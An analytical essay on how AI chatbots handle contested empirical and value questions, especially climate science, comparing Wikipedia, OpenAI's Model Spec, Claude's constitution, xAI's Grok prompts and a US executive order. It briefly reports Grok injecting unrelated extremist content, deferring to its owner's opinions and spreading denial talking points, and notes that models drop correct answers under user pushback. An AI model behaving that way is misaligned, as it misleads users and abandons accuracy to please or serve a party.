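An agency that puts *F* at 100 and *M* at 400 has a threshold of 20%. It announces the link because the expected harm is 0.7 × 100 = 70, against 0.3 × 400 = 120 for denying it. An agency with the two values reversed has a threshold of 80% and denies the link, because the expected harm is 30, against 280 for announcing it. Both agencies used the same data and calculated correctly. A chatbot that tells users "there is no link" passes on the second agency's priorities along with its finding, and users who would have set a lower threshold can't tell that the answer depends on those priorities.

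Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed that such judgements enter well before the conclusion. One of her cases concerns rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Calling borderline tissue cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling it harmless risks people's health, so the choice has consequences before anyone calculates a probability.

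The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities, without accepting or rejecting anything, and leaving decisions to people who know what is at stake. The same batch of polio vaccine, for example, might be safe enough for animals but not for children. Rudner's answer was that someone who reports a probability of 30% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability. Rudner was right, and Douglas's slides show how values could affect the figure. Even so, "about 30% on present evidence" leaves far more of the decision to users than a yes or a no, and the IPCC's confidence terms work similarly.

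The conclusions still depend on the evidence. If new evidence raised the probability to 99.9%, both imaginary agencies would announce the link. An agency would hold back only if it considered a false alarm more than 999 times as bad as a missed link. The evidence for human-caused warming is so strong that almost any reasonable threshold gives the same answer. Thresholds matter much more for a newly reported side effect, or for the share of a pay gap that discrimination explains. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence a scientist requires but may not replace evidence. Someone who fears regulation may ask for stronger proof of warming, for example, but may not treat that fear as evidence that the thermometers are wrong.

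### Using science to settle political disputes

The British geographer Mike Hulme and the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. both accept that humans are warming the planet, but they object to how people try to use the science. In the Guardian in 2007, Hulme argued that disagreements about technology, private enterprise and duties to distant people often pass for disputes about scientific truth. His *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009) traces the conflict to differences over matters such as risk, religion, economics and the role of government, which more climate research would not remove.

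In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) imagines a group of people who learn that a tornado may be heading towards them. They all want to survive, so information about its path nearly settles what they should do. If they had to decide whether to allow abortion, no amount of scientific information would settle it, because they want different things. Pielke thinks experts mislead the public when they treat a conflict of values as if information could settle it. He uses the term "stealth issue advocacy" for promoting a policy while claiming only to report the science. An "honest broker" instead sets out a range of options with their likely effects and leaves the choice to others.

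By this standard, "the science says that governments must close coal plants" is advocacy even if every figure behind it is correct. The same goes for the claim that vaccine science requires schools to exclude unvaccinated children. An answer could instead estimate how many infections such a rule would prevent, then describe the conflict between parental choice and protecting other pupils.

Hulme's diagnosis fits some disputes better than others. Many people who oppose climate policy also say that the warming is natural, and an answer that went straight to their values would leave that false claim uncorrected. Pielke's broker raises a different problem, because somebody must choose which options to present. Van der Ven would want them to include limits on economic growth, whereas a conservative might want adaptation to a warmer climate, or a decision to do less and accept some of the damage.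 Pielke suggests that groups of experts with varied views make better honest brokers than individuals do. No such group reviews each chatbot answer, so the range of options depends largely on the training text and developers' rules. In the United States it may also depend on the government, which in 2025 issued an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies.

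## The case for separating facts from values, and the rules written to do it

A middle view, which draws on both camps, is that a chatbot should state plainly what the evidence supports and, where people disagree about values, describe the disagreement without taking a side. It would say that humans have caused global warming, but if asked about a carbon tax, it would explain the tax's likely effects and why people want or oppose one, much as Pielke's honest broker would. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked under a similar rule for about twenty years, and AI developers and the US government have since written their own.

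### Wikipedia's due weight

Wikipedia's policy on neutrality requires editors to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors call this "due weight". A view that millions of people hold but few reliable sources support gets little or no space. The general article on the Earth doesn't present the flat-Earth view as a rival theory. The rule also discourages false balance on subjects such as global warming and vaccines.

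Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors attribute opinions to the people who hold them, even opinions that almost everybody shares. For example, an article should not state that genocide is evil, but may report that a named person has called it evil. This replaces a value judgement with an empirical claim about who made it, which readers can check. But editors still have to decide which sources are reliable, and critics dispute those decisions. Elon Musk has called the site "Wokepedia", and in October 2025 his company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative.

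*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four AI models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and one from the French company Mistral) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. The researchers gave the models a definition of neutrality, adapted from Wikipedia's, that included presenting significant views proportionally, distinguishing facts from opinions and not exaggerating fringe views. They based each politician's ideology on scores that human experts had given the politician's party.

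The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, against 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones. All four found more bias in Grokipedia on average, even Grok, although the gap in Grok's ratings was small (0.42 against 0.38, where 2 is the maximum). Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties and was less favourable to those whose parties support LGBT equality, whereas Wikipedia slightly favoured politicians from parties that support it. Ideology explained about 22% of the variation in the Grokipedia ratings and 6% in the Wikipedia ratings.

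It might seem unfair to judge Grokipedia by a definition of neutrality adapted from Wikipedia's, so Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs. 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This doesn't fully resolve the concern, because models are often trained on Wikipedia and may learn what "neutral" means partly from it. The team also didn't check the ratings against human readers. The audit is reasonable evidence that Grokipedia's treatment of politicians depends more on their ideology, but it didn't test articles on climate, discrimination or vaccines.

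The audit also shows how much a written definition leaves open to interpretation. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, and all four models gave the same rating only 24% of the time. They rarely disagreed about the direction of a bias, but their thresholds for calling an article biased varied widely.

### Sorting questions by type at OpenAI

OpenAI (2025) sets out longer rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version sorts questions by type. For "Is the Earth flat?", the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But for "Is genocide justified?" or "Should slavery be legal?", it should clearly answer that these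 are wrong, because they are fundamental violations of human rights.

That last instruction departs from Wikipedia's rules, under which editors may report that others condemn genocide but may not condemn it themselves. This is partly because readers of an encyclopedia article on genocide expect to learn what happened, while someone who asks a chatbot whether genocide is justified wants an answer. Responding with a survey of opinions would suggest that the question is open.

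On subjects with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each position and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support can conflict. If 40% of the public but only 2% of specialists accept a claim, a 200-word answer would give it 80 words based on public acceptance and 4 based on specialist acceptance. Wikipedia's policy expressly excludes public opinion when deciding how much space a view gets. OpenAI similarly favors views that reliable sources support, but it doesn't specify whose acceptance matters.

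Sorting whole questions also causes trouble when one question contains several kinds of claim. The Model Spec's example answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" describes the revenue that higher taxes could raise, then notes that "opponents suggest" they could discourage investment. Whether they do, and by how much, is an empirical question that economists have studied. But the answer presents the effect only as something opponents suggest, so the reader can't tell how strong the evidence is. Separating the facts from the values within each side's case is harder than giving each side a paragraph, but a careful answer would do it.

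OpenAI says the reason for this reticence is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. It wants the model to have no agenda of its own, and it counts selective emphasis, omission and refusal to discuss a polarising subject as ways of steering people. The model may tell users that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it shouldn't try to persuade them. However, a user can request a one-sided essay, and a company that builds on OpenAI's models can have them answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that people reading such an answer may not know the company has changed the default.

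OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why do vaccines cause autism?" In October the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users may still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new wording in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

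### Judgement at Anthropic and scepticism at xAI

Anthropic relies less on sorting facts from values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that the company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement in Claude to giving it strict rules. They say judgement copes better with cases nobody foresaw, but accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. This drawback matters for political bias because a critic who finds a slanted answer from Claude will have a harder time proving that it broke a rule.

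Under the constitution of January 2026, Claude should be factually accurate about politically sensitive topics, prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones, and present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The last rule applies to empirical and moral questions alike. Claude should give several perspectives on an unsettled empirical question, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but may give a plain answer to a moral question on which nearly everybody agrees.

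Whether a moral consensus exists depends on whose views are counted. Same-sex marriage is widely accepted in the Netherlands but illegal in many other countries, including Nigeria, so an AI that relied on moral consensus could give Dutch and Nigerian users different answers, or treat the question as open for both. Scientific consensus is easier to identify because most subjects have a recognisable community of researchers.

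xAI published Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One of them told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. In July 2025 the company added instructions to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics, and to assume that subjective views from the media are biased. The line about "politically incorrect" claims came in at the same time, and xAI removed it from the prompt for Grok's account on X after the "MechaHitler" posts. Then users noticed that Grok was searching for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. xAI responded with an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the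 company.

These instructions also aim for due weight, but by a different method. A search that covers all parties suits a question about a carbon tax, where the parties want different things. It is riskier on vaccines, because campaigners against vaccination are one of the parties, and finding their pages doesn't show how much weight they deserve. The answer then depends on how well Grok judges what the evidence supports. It is reasonable to treat media opinion with suspicion, but the same caution would apply to opinions posted on X.

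xAI's rules are also easier to change than the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic use their documents in training, which takes time, whereas a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. That lets xAI correct a mistake quickly, but it also lets it introduce one quickly, as the events of May and July 2025 showed.

### The order against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 in July 2025, allows federal agencies to procure only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological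 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The White House justifies the order with examples of AI outputs that put social aims ahead of accuracy. One model's images changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Another model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Supporters can fairly reply that no taxpayer should have to fund a tool that misrepresents history for ideological reasons. OpenAI evidently agreed that the second answer was wrong, since its October 2025 Model Spec requires a "Yes" to nearly the same question, whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war.

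The two principles closely resemble the middle view, but the order's definition of DEI does not. It begins with the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex, which nobody defends. It then lists the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Unconscious bias is at least partly an empirical hypothesis that people treat others differently because of associations they are unaware of. Psychologists disagree about how well tests measure it and how much it affects behaviour. The causal theory in "systemic racism" can also be tested, so a model that never mentioned either concept would leave out explanations that researchers are examining. A government that classes a hypothesis as dogma before the evidence has settled it is deciding a factual dispute by decree, which the first principle is meant to prevent.

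The list's effect depends on enforcement. It appears in the order's section on purpose, not in its rules. The order lets companies meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and gives them latitude to take different approaches. On a generous reading, a company need only avoid hidden ideological tuning. But the White House also had agencies add a contract term under which a company may have to pay to remove a model that fails to comply. A cautious supplier might therefore avoid the listed concepts altogether.

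In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued its guidance in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must obtain basic information from suppliers, such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model was built, and users must have a way to report outputs that breach the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause that included the two principles. This approach relies more on paperwork than on assessing individual answers, so it leaves open how an official would decide whether a particular sentence about hiring was ideological.

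The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in 2025 that the government was using its buying power to push companies towards its own views and away from work on reducing bias in AI. Companies rarely want to maintain a separate model for one customer, so the government's terms could affect what ordinary users see. But every large buyer sets conditions, and the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI. The objection is stronger on the question of who applies the conditions, because a president who thinks systemic racism is a dogma appoints the people who will judge neutrality, and a later president could list different ideas as dogma.

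On the day of the order, the administration also published its AI Action Plan, which recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change and DEI from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary guidance to help organisations identify and manage the risks of AI systems. One of its headings calls for diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages those risks. Supporters can argue that such aims are political and have no place in a technical standard. That argument is strongest for staffing and weaker for misinformation, because a chatbot that invents a vaccine side effect is inaccurate by anyone's standard. Removing the words would not require developers to change any model's answers about warming, but it would give them one less reason to check those answers.

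### Five questions under five sets of rules

Most of these texts state general principles, so their effects are easier to see on particular questions. Applying them to five common questions would lead to roughly these answers.

| Question | Wikipedia | Model Spec (October 2025) | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | xAI's instructions (July 2025) | Order 14319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have humans caused recent warming? | Yes, as a fact | Yes, on the evidence | Yes, because there is consensus | Yes, after checking all parties' sources | A truthful answer |
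| Should there be a carbon tax? | Views with names attached | Best case for each side, no stance | Several perspectives | Sources from all parties | No hidden partisan judgement |
| Do employers discriminate in hiring? | Findings as facts, disputed causes attributed | What the evidence supports | Findings, and several views on disputed causes | Findings, with media opinion discounted | Truthful findings, but some explanations count as DEI |
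| Is affirmative action right? | Views with names attached | Both sides, no stance | Several perspectives | Sources from all parties | No hidden ideological judgement |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | No, as a fact | No, on the evidence | No, because there is consensus | No, after checking all parties' sources | A truthful answer |

The texts agree on a good deal. Under all of them, a model should report that humans have warmed the planet, and a developer may not slip a recommendation for a carbon tax into an answer presented as neutral. Order 14319 calls for scientific inquiry and contains no exception for climate, so someone who objects to a chatbot's account of the cause of warming can't appeal to the order.

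But the texts give little help with the factual part of a dispute like the one over a carbon tax. Wikipedia's separation of facts from opinions comes closest to requiring that an answer address that part first. A model that only collected sources from all parties could report two incompatible forecasts of the tax's effects without checking either.

Affirmative action is one of OpenAI's examples. In one acceptable answer, the model declines to give an opinion and offers to present different perspectives. In another, it briefly reports that proponents want to level the playing field for groups affected by past injustice, while critics regard favouring people by group as a form of discrimination. Both answers are fair but not very informative. A fuller answer would add what the law allows and how such policies have affected admissions or hiring. The Model Spec supports this with its instruction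 to present relevant context, including laws.

The texts diverge most on hiring. In many experiments, researchers have sent employers matched applications from people of different races, so a model can report measured differences in callbacks. If the user then asks why employers behave this way, most of the texts would let the model describe unconscious bias as one disputed explanation among others. Under the order, that description might count as incorporating a listed concept. But leaving out a documented gap would count as suppressing factual information about race, which is also on the list. A supplier's safest answer, and also the best one, would give the size of the gap, the competing explanations and the quality of the evidence for each.

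The order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is contradictory, but on vaccines and autism, officials could disagree about which information is reliable. Large studies have found no link, but in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based. An official who treated the agency's page as reliable could demand a hedged answer, while one who looked at the studies would not. Due weight gives a clearer result, because Wikipedia's editors can treat the page as one source among many and weigh it against the published research.

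### Who decides what is settled

All these rules need somebody to decide which questions are settled, and the main objection to the middle view is that this decision is itself a judgement, often a political one. Critics raised this objection in 2025, when OpenAI published an earlier version of the Model Spec that emphasised neutrality and "important context". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive or disingenuous to imply that such context can be separated from controversy. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* argued that rolling back "humanistic protections" is also a political stance. Mowshowitz makes the more practical complaint that many of the new examples in the 2026 text have such obvious answers that they teach the model little about difficult cases. The flat Earth and genocide have the same weakness as examples, because they mark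 the two ends of the scale and leave most of the middle to the model.

Separating facts from values takes judgement, but defenders can argue that the judgement need not be partisan. Someone who opposes every climate policy can still judge that the evidence for warming is overwhelming, because that judgement concerns only the evidence. People on both sides can also check whether a developer applies one standard throughout, for example by testing whether it accepts well-supported claims as settled just as readily when they embarrass the left as when they embarrass the right. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built tests of political bias in their models. Refusing to separate facts from values doesn't avoid the problem, since hedging on settled questions also misleads people.

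Publishing the rules also helps. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that more capable and widely used AI needs a clear public framework for its behaviour. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). People can quote a published rule against the company that wrote it, but they have far less to cite when a slant comes from thousands of small choices in training.

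This reply is convincing for empirical claims but less so for moral ones. In 1800 slavery was legal across much of the world and had many respectable defenders, so a chatbot that looked for moral consensus would have presented both sides. OpenAI's rule about fundamental human rights would have produced the right answer, but only because the rule contains a moral commitment of its own, which hardly anyone now objects to. But both sides of a dispute can appeal to that commitment. Opponents of affirmative action call it racial discrimination, and some supporters say that a society without it continues to violate the right to equality. The rule can't determine which side is right, so a chatbot that follows it has to explain what each side means by discrimination and leave the question open.

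## Where climate science ends and climate policy begins

People use "climate science" for claims ranging from thermometer readings to the case for a particular tax. This makes separating facts from values harder for a chatbot than the large number of measurements suggests. Researchers agree far more about some of these claims than about others, and a chatbot that treats them all alike will be too confident about policy or too doubtful about the warming itself.

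### Seven claims, from measurement to policy

| Claim | Kind of claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The planet has warmed | Empirical | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Humans caused most of the warming | Empirical | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Particular weather extremes have worsened | Empirical | Very strong for heat, good for heavy rain, mixed for hurricanes |
| Future damage will be of a given size | Empirical, with value judgements in any total | Direction clear, size uncertain |
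| The damage is a "crisis" | Part empirical, part value judgement | Shows serious harm, can't rank it against other problems |
| Emissions should fall by a given date | Policy recommendation | Shows what a temperature target requires, not which target to choose |
| A given tax or ban is right | Policy recommendation | Differs for each measure, and never sufficient alone |

The IPCC grades its findings by confidence and likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", though Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, note that the final reports mostly leave out "very low" findings. Likelihood terms express probabilities: "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. Confidence can be high even when the probability is low. A gambler can be very confident that a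 fair die has only a one-in-six chance of landing on six. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or that experts disagree about it, and the claim may still be true.

Readers easily misunderstand these terms. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, describes eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People who read that an outcome was "unlikely" inferred less agreement among scientists than people who read that it had "a small probability". A chatbot that copies the IPCC's vocabulary can therefore still mislead readers unless it adds the percentage.

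The IPCC estimates that the Earth warmed by about 1.1°C between the late nineteenth century and the decade to 2020. The National Academies (2025), private non-profits that advise the United States on science, reviewed the evidence again and concluded that greenhouse gases from human activity are the main cause. No known natural influence, such as the Sun or volcanoes, explains the warming.

The evidence for trends in extreme weather is stronger for some types than for others. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC judged it virtually certain that heatwaves have become more frequent and intense over most land since the 1950s. It had low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of hurricanes, but judged it likely that a larger share now reach the strongest categories. An AI answer that "extreme weather is getting worse" is therefore accurate for heat but oversimplifies the evidence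 on hurricanes.

A forecast of damage depends on how much people will emit, how strongly the climate will respond and how well societies will cope. The IPCC's projections for 2100 run from 1.4°C to 4.4°C of warming, mostly because they assume different levels of emissions. Pielke warns in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that many readers mistake such ranges for probabilities. In 2026 climate researchers moved away from RCP8.5, the scenario at the top of the range, because the world had not burned as much coal as the scenario assumed. The liberal watchdog group Media Matters records the reaction in *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Hausfather replied that researchers now create different scenarios because the world has changed in the past 15 years.

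The change to the scenario does not affect the physics, since RCP8.5 described what would happen if emissions rose very steeply. But Pielke's complaint about its use is fair, because many researchers and journalists presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", though its creators had attached no likelihood to it. A chatbot trained on their articles could easily present damage figures based on RCP8.5 as the expected future. To avoid this, an answer about damage has to name the emissions path its figures assume.

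Economic forecasts are even less certain. In *Investors delude themselves on climate impacts, report says*, Rahim (2026) reports that a group of UK researchers thinks the forecasts that governments and large investors rely on dangerously understate the threat, while the US Department of Energy has argued that the damage will be smaller than people commonly believe. Much of this disagreement is empirical, but any estimate of the total damage also depends on how much weight the economist gives to future generations.

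Calling the damage a "crisis", like calling it "serious", adds a judgement about its priority. A chatbot can describe the harm plainly without using the word "crisis" itself.

Deadlines for cutting emissions usually assume a temperature target without stating it. Earth Hero criticised seven chatbots for not mentioning that emissions would have to fall by nearly half by 2030 to keep warming within 1.5°C. That is an empirical claim, and the chatbots could well have included it. But the 1.5°C limit is a goal that governments chose to pursue in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The IPCC estimates that the world would need to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in the early 2050s to hold warming to 1.5°C, and in the early 2070s to hold it to 2°C. The statement "Emissions must reach net zero by 2050" therefore assumes the 1.5°C target.

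Whether a particular tax or ban is right depends on more than the climate. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that repealing US emission standards for cars and power plants will do about $780 billion of harm through ordinary air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits. Someone who didn't care about warming could support the standards for that reason, while someone else might prefer a carbon tax that cuts emissions as much but more cheaply.

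### What the 97% and 99% figures count

Chatbots and campaigners often support climate claims with a percentage. The best known comes from *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013). Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published from 1991 to 2011. Two people rated each abstract without seeing the author or journal.

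Cook and colleagues found that 66.4% of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% called the cause uncertain. The famous 97.1% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Cook and colleagues also invited 8,547 authors to rate their own papers in full. Only 14% responded, and they rated 97.2% of the papers that took a position as endorsing human causation. They also rated more than half of the papers with neutral abstracts as endorsing it.

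The economist Richard Tol objected in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) that the sample was unrepresentative, contained many irrelevant papers and came with incomplete data. These are reasons to doubt the exact figure. The raters also initially disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings, and Cook and colleagues acknowledge that all the raters already accepted the consensus. But scientists' ratings of their own papers are a partial check on the volunteers, and Tol himself did not reject the conclusion. Cook's team quotes him in *24 errors*, a reply to his paper, as having "very little reason to doubt" the consensus.

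Lynas, Houlton and Perry repeated the exercise for newer research in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021). They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published between 2012 and 2020, and removed 282 that were not about the climate itself. Four of the remaining 2,718 abstracts rejected human-caused warming. The team subtracted those four and reported a consensus of 99.85%.

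That calculation counts the 1,869 abstracts that took no position as agreeing. Lynas and colleagues defend this by comparing climate science with geology, where few papers restate that continents move. They also report a figure of 99.53% with those abstracts excluded. In addition, they searched the whole collection for words typical of sceptical papers and found 28 sceptical papers among the thousand most likely candidates.

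A group of Israeli scientists replied in *Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023) that one could just as well count only the papers that endorse the claim, which would give 32%. (The correct figure is 31%, because their count includes 47 papers that Lynas and colleagues had excluded.) They concede that the true level of agreement is probably at neither end of this range. Their better argument is that sceptical authors may tone down their abstracts to get past reviewers. They chose 50 papers that reject the consensus in the main text and rated only the abstracts, 54% of which would have passed as neutral or supportive.

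The critics' own figure allows a rough correction. If only 46% of sceptical papers can be identified from their abstracts, the four that Lynas and colleagues found would represent about nine out of 2,718, and 99.7% would still not reject human-caused warming. Applying the same correction to the lower end of Lynas and colleagues' confidence interval gives about 99.2%. These figures are approximate because the 50 papers were not a random sample of sceptical research, but sceptical papers that abstracts don't reveal would have to be far more common than the critics' test suggests to change the conclusion.

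The vagueness of the claim "humans are causing warming" matters more. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* points out that it could mean humans are causing more than half of the warming or only some of it. Both surveys accepted papers that didn't say how much. In Lynas and colleagues' random sample, only 20 abstracts stated whether the human share was above or below half, and 19 of them put it above. Twenty abstracts are too few to establish the size of the human share. The case that humans caused most of the warming rests on measurements and physics, which the National Academies and the IPCC have assessed directly.

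The percentages therefore cover the claims that the planet has warmed and that humans are causing it. They do not cover hurricanes, the cost of future damage, the word "crisis", deadlines or taxes, though people often extend them beyond what was measured. A tweet posted in Barack Obama's name, reproduced by Ikon London Magazine, said that 97% of scientists agree climate change is "real, man-made and dangerous". The survey had counted papers and had not assessed danger. The Google answer that reported "over 99% consensus among scientists" contained a similar error, because a count of papers doesn't measure what proportion of scientists agree. It would be accurate to say that almost no published climate research disputes human-caused warming.

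### When a government and the scientific bodies disagree

In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors, who included Judith Curry. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was proposing to withdraw its 2009 "endangerment finding". This finding, that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, was the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

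The summary on the Department of Energy's *Climate* page does not deny that carbon dioxide causes warming. It lists four main conclusions that bear on policy:

- US historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense.
- Warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe.
- Aggressive policies to cut emissions could do more harm than good.
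- US policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

Most of the list concerns damage and policy, where the evidence is less settled. However, *credible climate planning* notes that the full report also disputes the causes of warming, and there it contradicts much stronger evidence.

The National Academies published their own assessment that September. A committee under Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, reviewed research published since 2009 and more than 200 public comments. It concluded that the EPA's finding had been accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger. It found that harm to Americans' health and welfare is "beyond scientific dispute". The National Academies paid for the study from their own endowments, though they too hoped to inform the EPA's decision.

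The two documents contradict each other less on extreme weather than the headlines suggested. The National Academies list more hot extremes, heavier single-day rainfall and more severe wildfires among the observed changes. They do not list hurricanes or tornadoes, for which the Department of Energy report finds no increase in US data. An accurate answer could include both findings and add that records from one country often contain too few rare storms to reveal a trend.

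Other parts of the government's report fared worse. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, asked specialists to check it line by line. The report said that climate models offer little guidance on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and that oversensitive models exaggerate future warming. Veronika Eyring, a professor of climate modelling, replied that the IPCC already allows for models that project too much warming. Her reply is strong because it means the objection applies to raw model output and much less to the IPCC's conclusions.

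The conclusion about small effects is harder to judge, because it mixes a calculation with a view about responsibility. Any single country's cuts will have a limited effect on global temperature, and a single American regulation will have less. But if a small effect were reason enough not to act, almost every country would be excused. Whether a country should cut emissions anyway depends on what it owes others and on whether its cuts would lead them to cut theirs too.

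In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law when it set up the group that wrote the report, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The law requires openness from committees that advise federal agencies. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) calls the report "dangerously slanted", but the Fund was a plaintiff in the case. The ruling concerned how the department assembled the group, so it does not show that the report is wrong.

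The EPA withdrew the endangerment finding in February 2026, and a coalition of states, cities and environmental groups sued. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), who supports the withdrawal, quotes the challengers' July motion to the court. They stated that the EPA no longer claimed to rely on the Department of Energy's report and had substituted a new analysis, under which limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. The case was still pending in August.

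A chatbot has to report this dispute without exaggerating it. "The US government has withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health" is true and worth telling a user. "Experts are divided over whether humans are warming the planet" doesn't follow from it, because a change in government policy doesn't change the measurements. The National Academies' assessment doesn't settle whether a particular vehicle standard is worth its cost.

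In *From Consensus to Complexity* (2026), a text generated for Curry's website, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes that it first described the Department of Energy's report as "a specific viewpoint" and treated the IPCC as authoritative, which it then calls a fundamental flaw. One conversation is weak evidence, especially as models sometimes abandon correct climate answers when users push back. Claude's first response was also mostly sound. A report by five authors chosen by a minister doesn't carry the same weight as an assessment of the whole literature, although its arguments still deserve an answer on the merits.

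### Chatbots that play down the science and chatbots that overstate it

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, has tested chatbots for years. In May 2025 he asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American, Grok cited the US science agencies NOAA and NASA on the risks, then contrasted their findings with the claims of people who play down those risks. Dessler recognised "well trodden denier talking points" that earlier versions had not used. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini kept to the scientific consensus on the cause and dangers of warming.

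Some of Grok's answer was less objectionable than Dessler's verdict implies. It mentioned the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg's view that adapting to warming is cheaper than drastically cutting emissions. That is a claim about costs and priorities, and a chatbot may reasonably include it in an answer about urgency if it also reports the evidence against it. But presenting natural variability or solar cycles as serious alternatives to human causes would be false balance. Théo Alves Da Costa, president of the French non-profit Data for Good, reported finding such arguments in Grok's output. He put its rate of misleading claims at about 10% and said no other major model had a rate that high.

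The other chatbots' answers also went beyond the science. Gemini's included the claim that "the scientific consensus is that climate change is an urgent threat to the planet", and ChatGPT's that "urgent action is required". Researchers broadly agree on the cause of warming and on many of its harms, but "urgent" includes a judgement about how soon people should bear the cost of acting. None of the surveys behind the 97% and 99% figures measured agreement on that. A later answer from Grok was more precise than either, stating that the planet will endure and that the immediate risks are to farming, infrastructure and vulnerable species.

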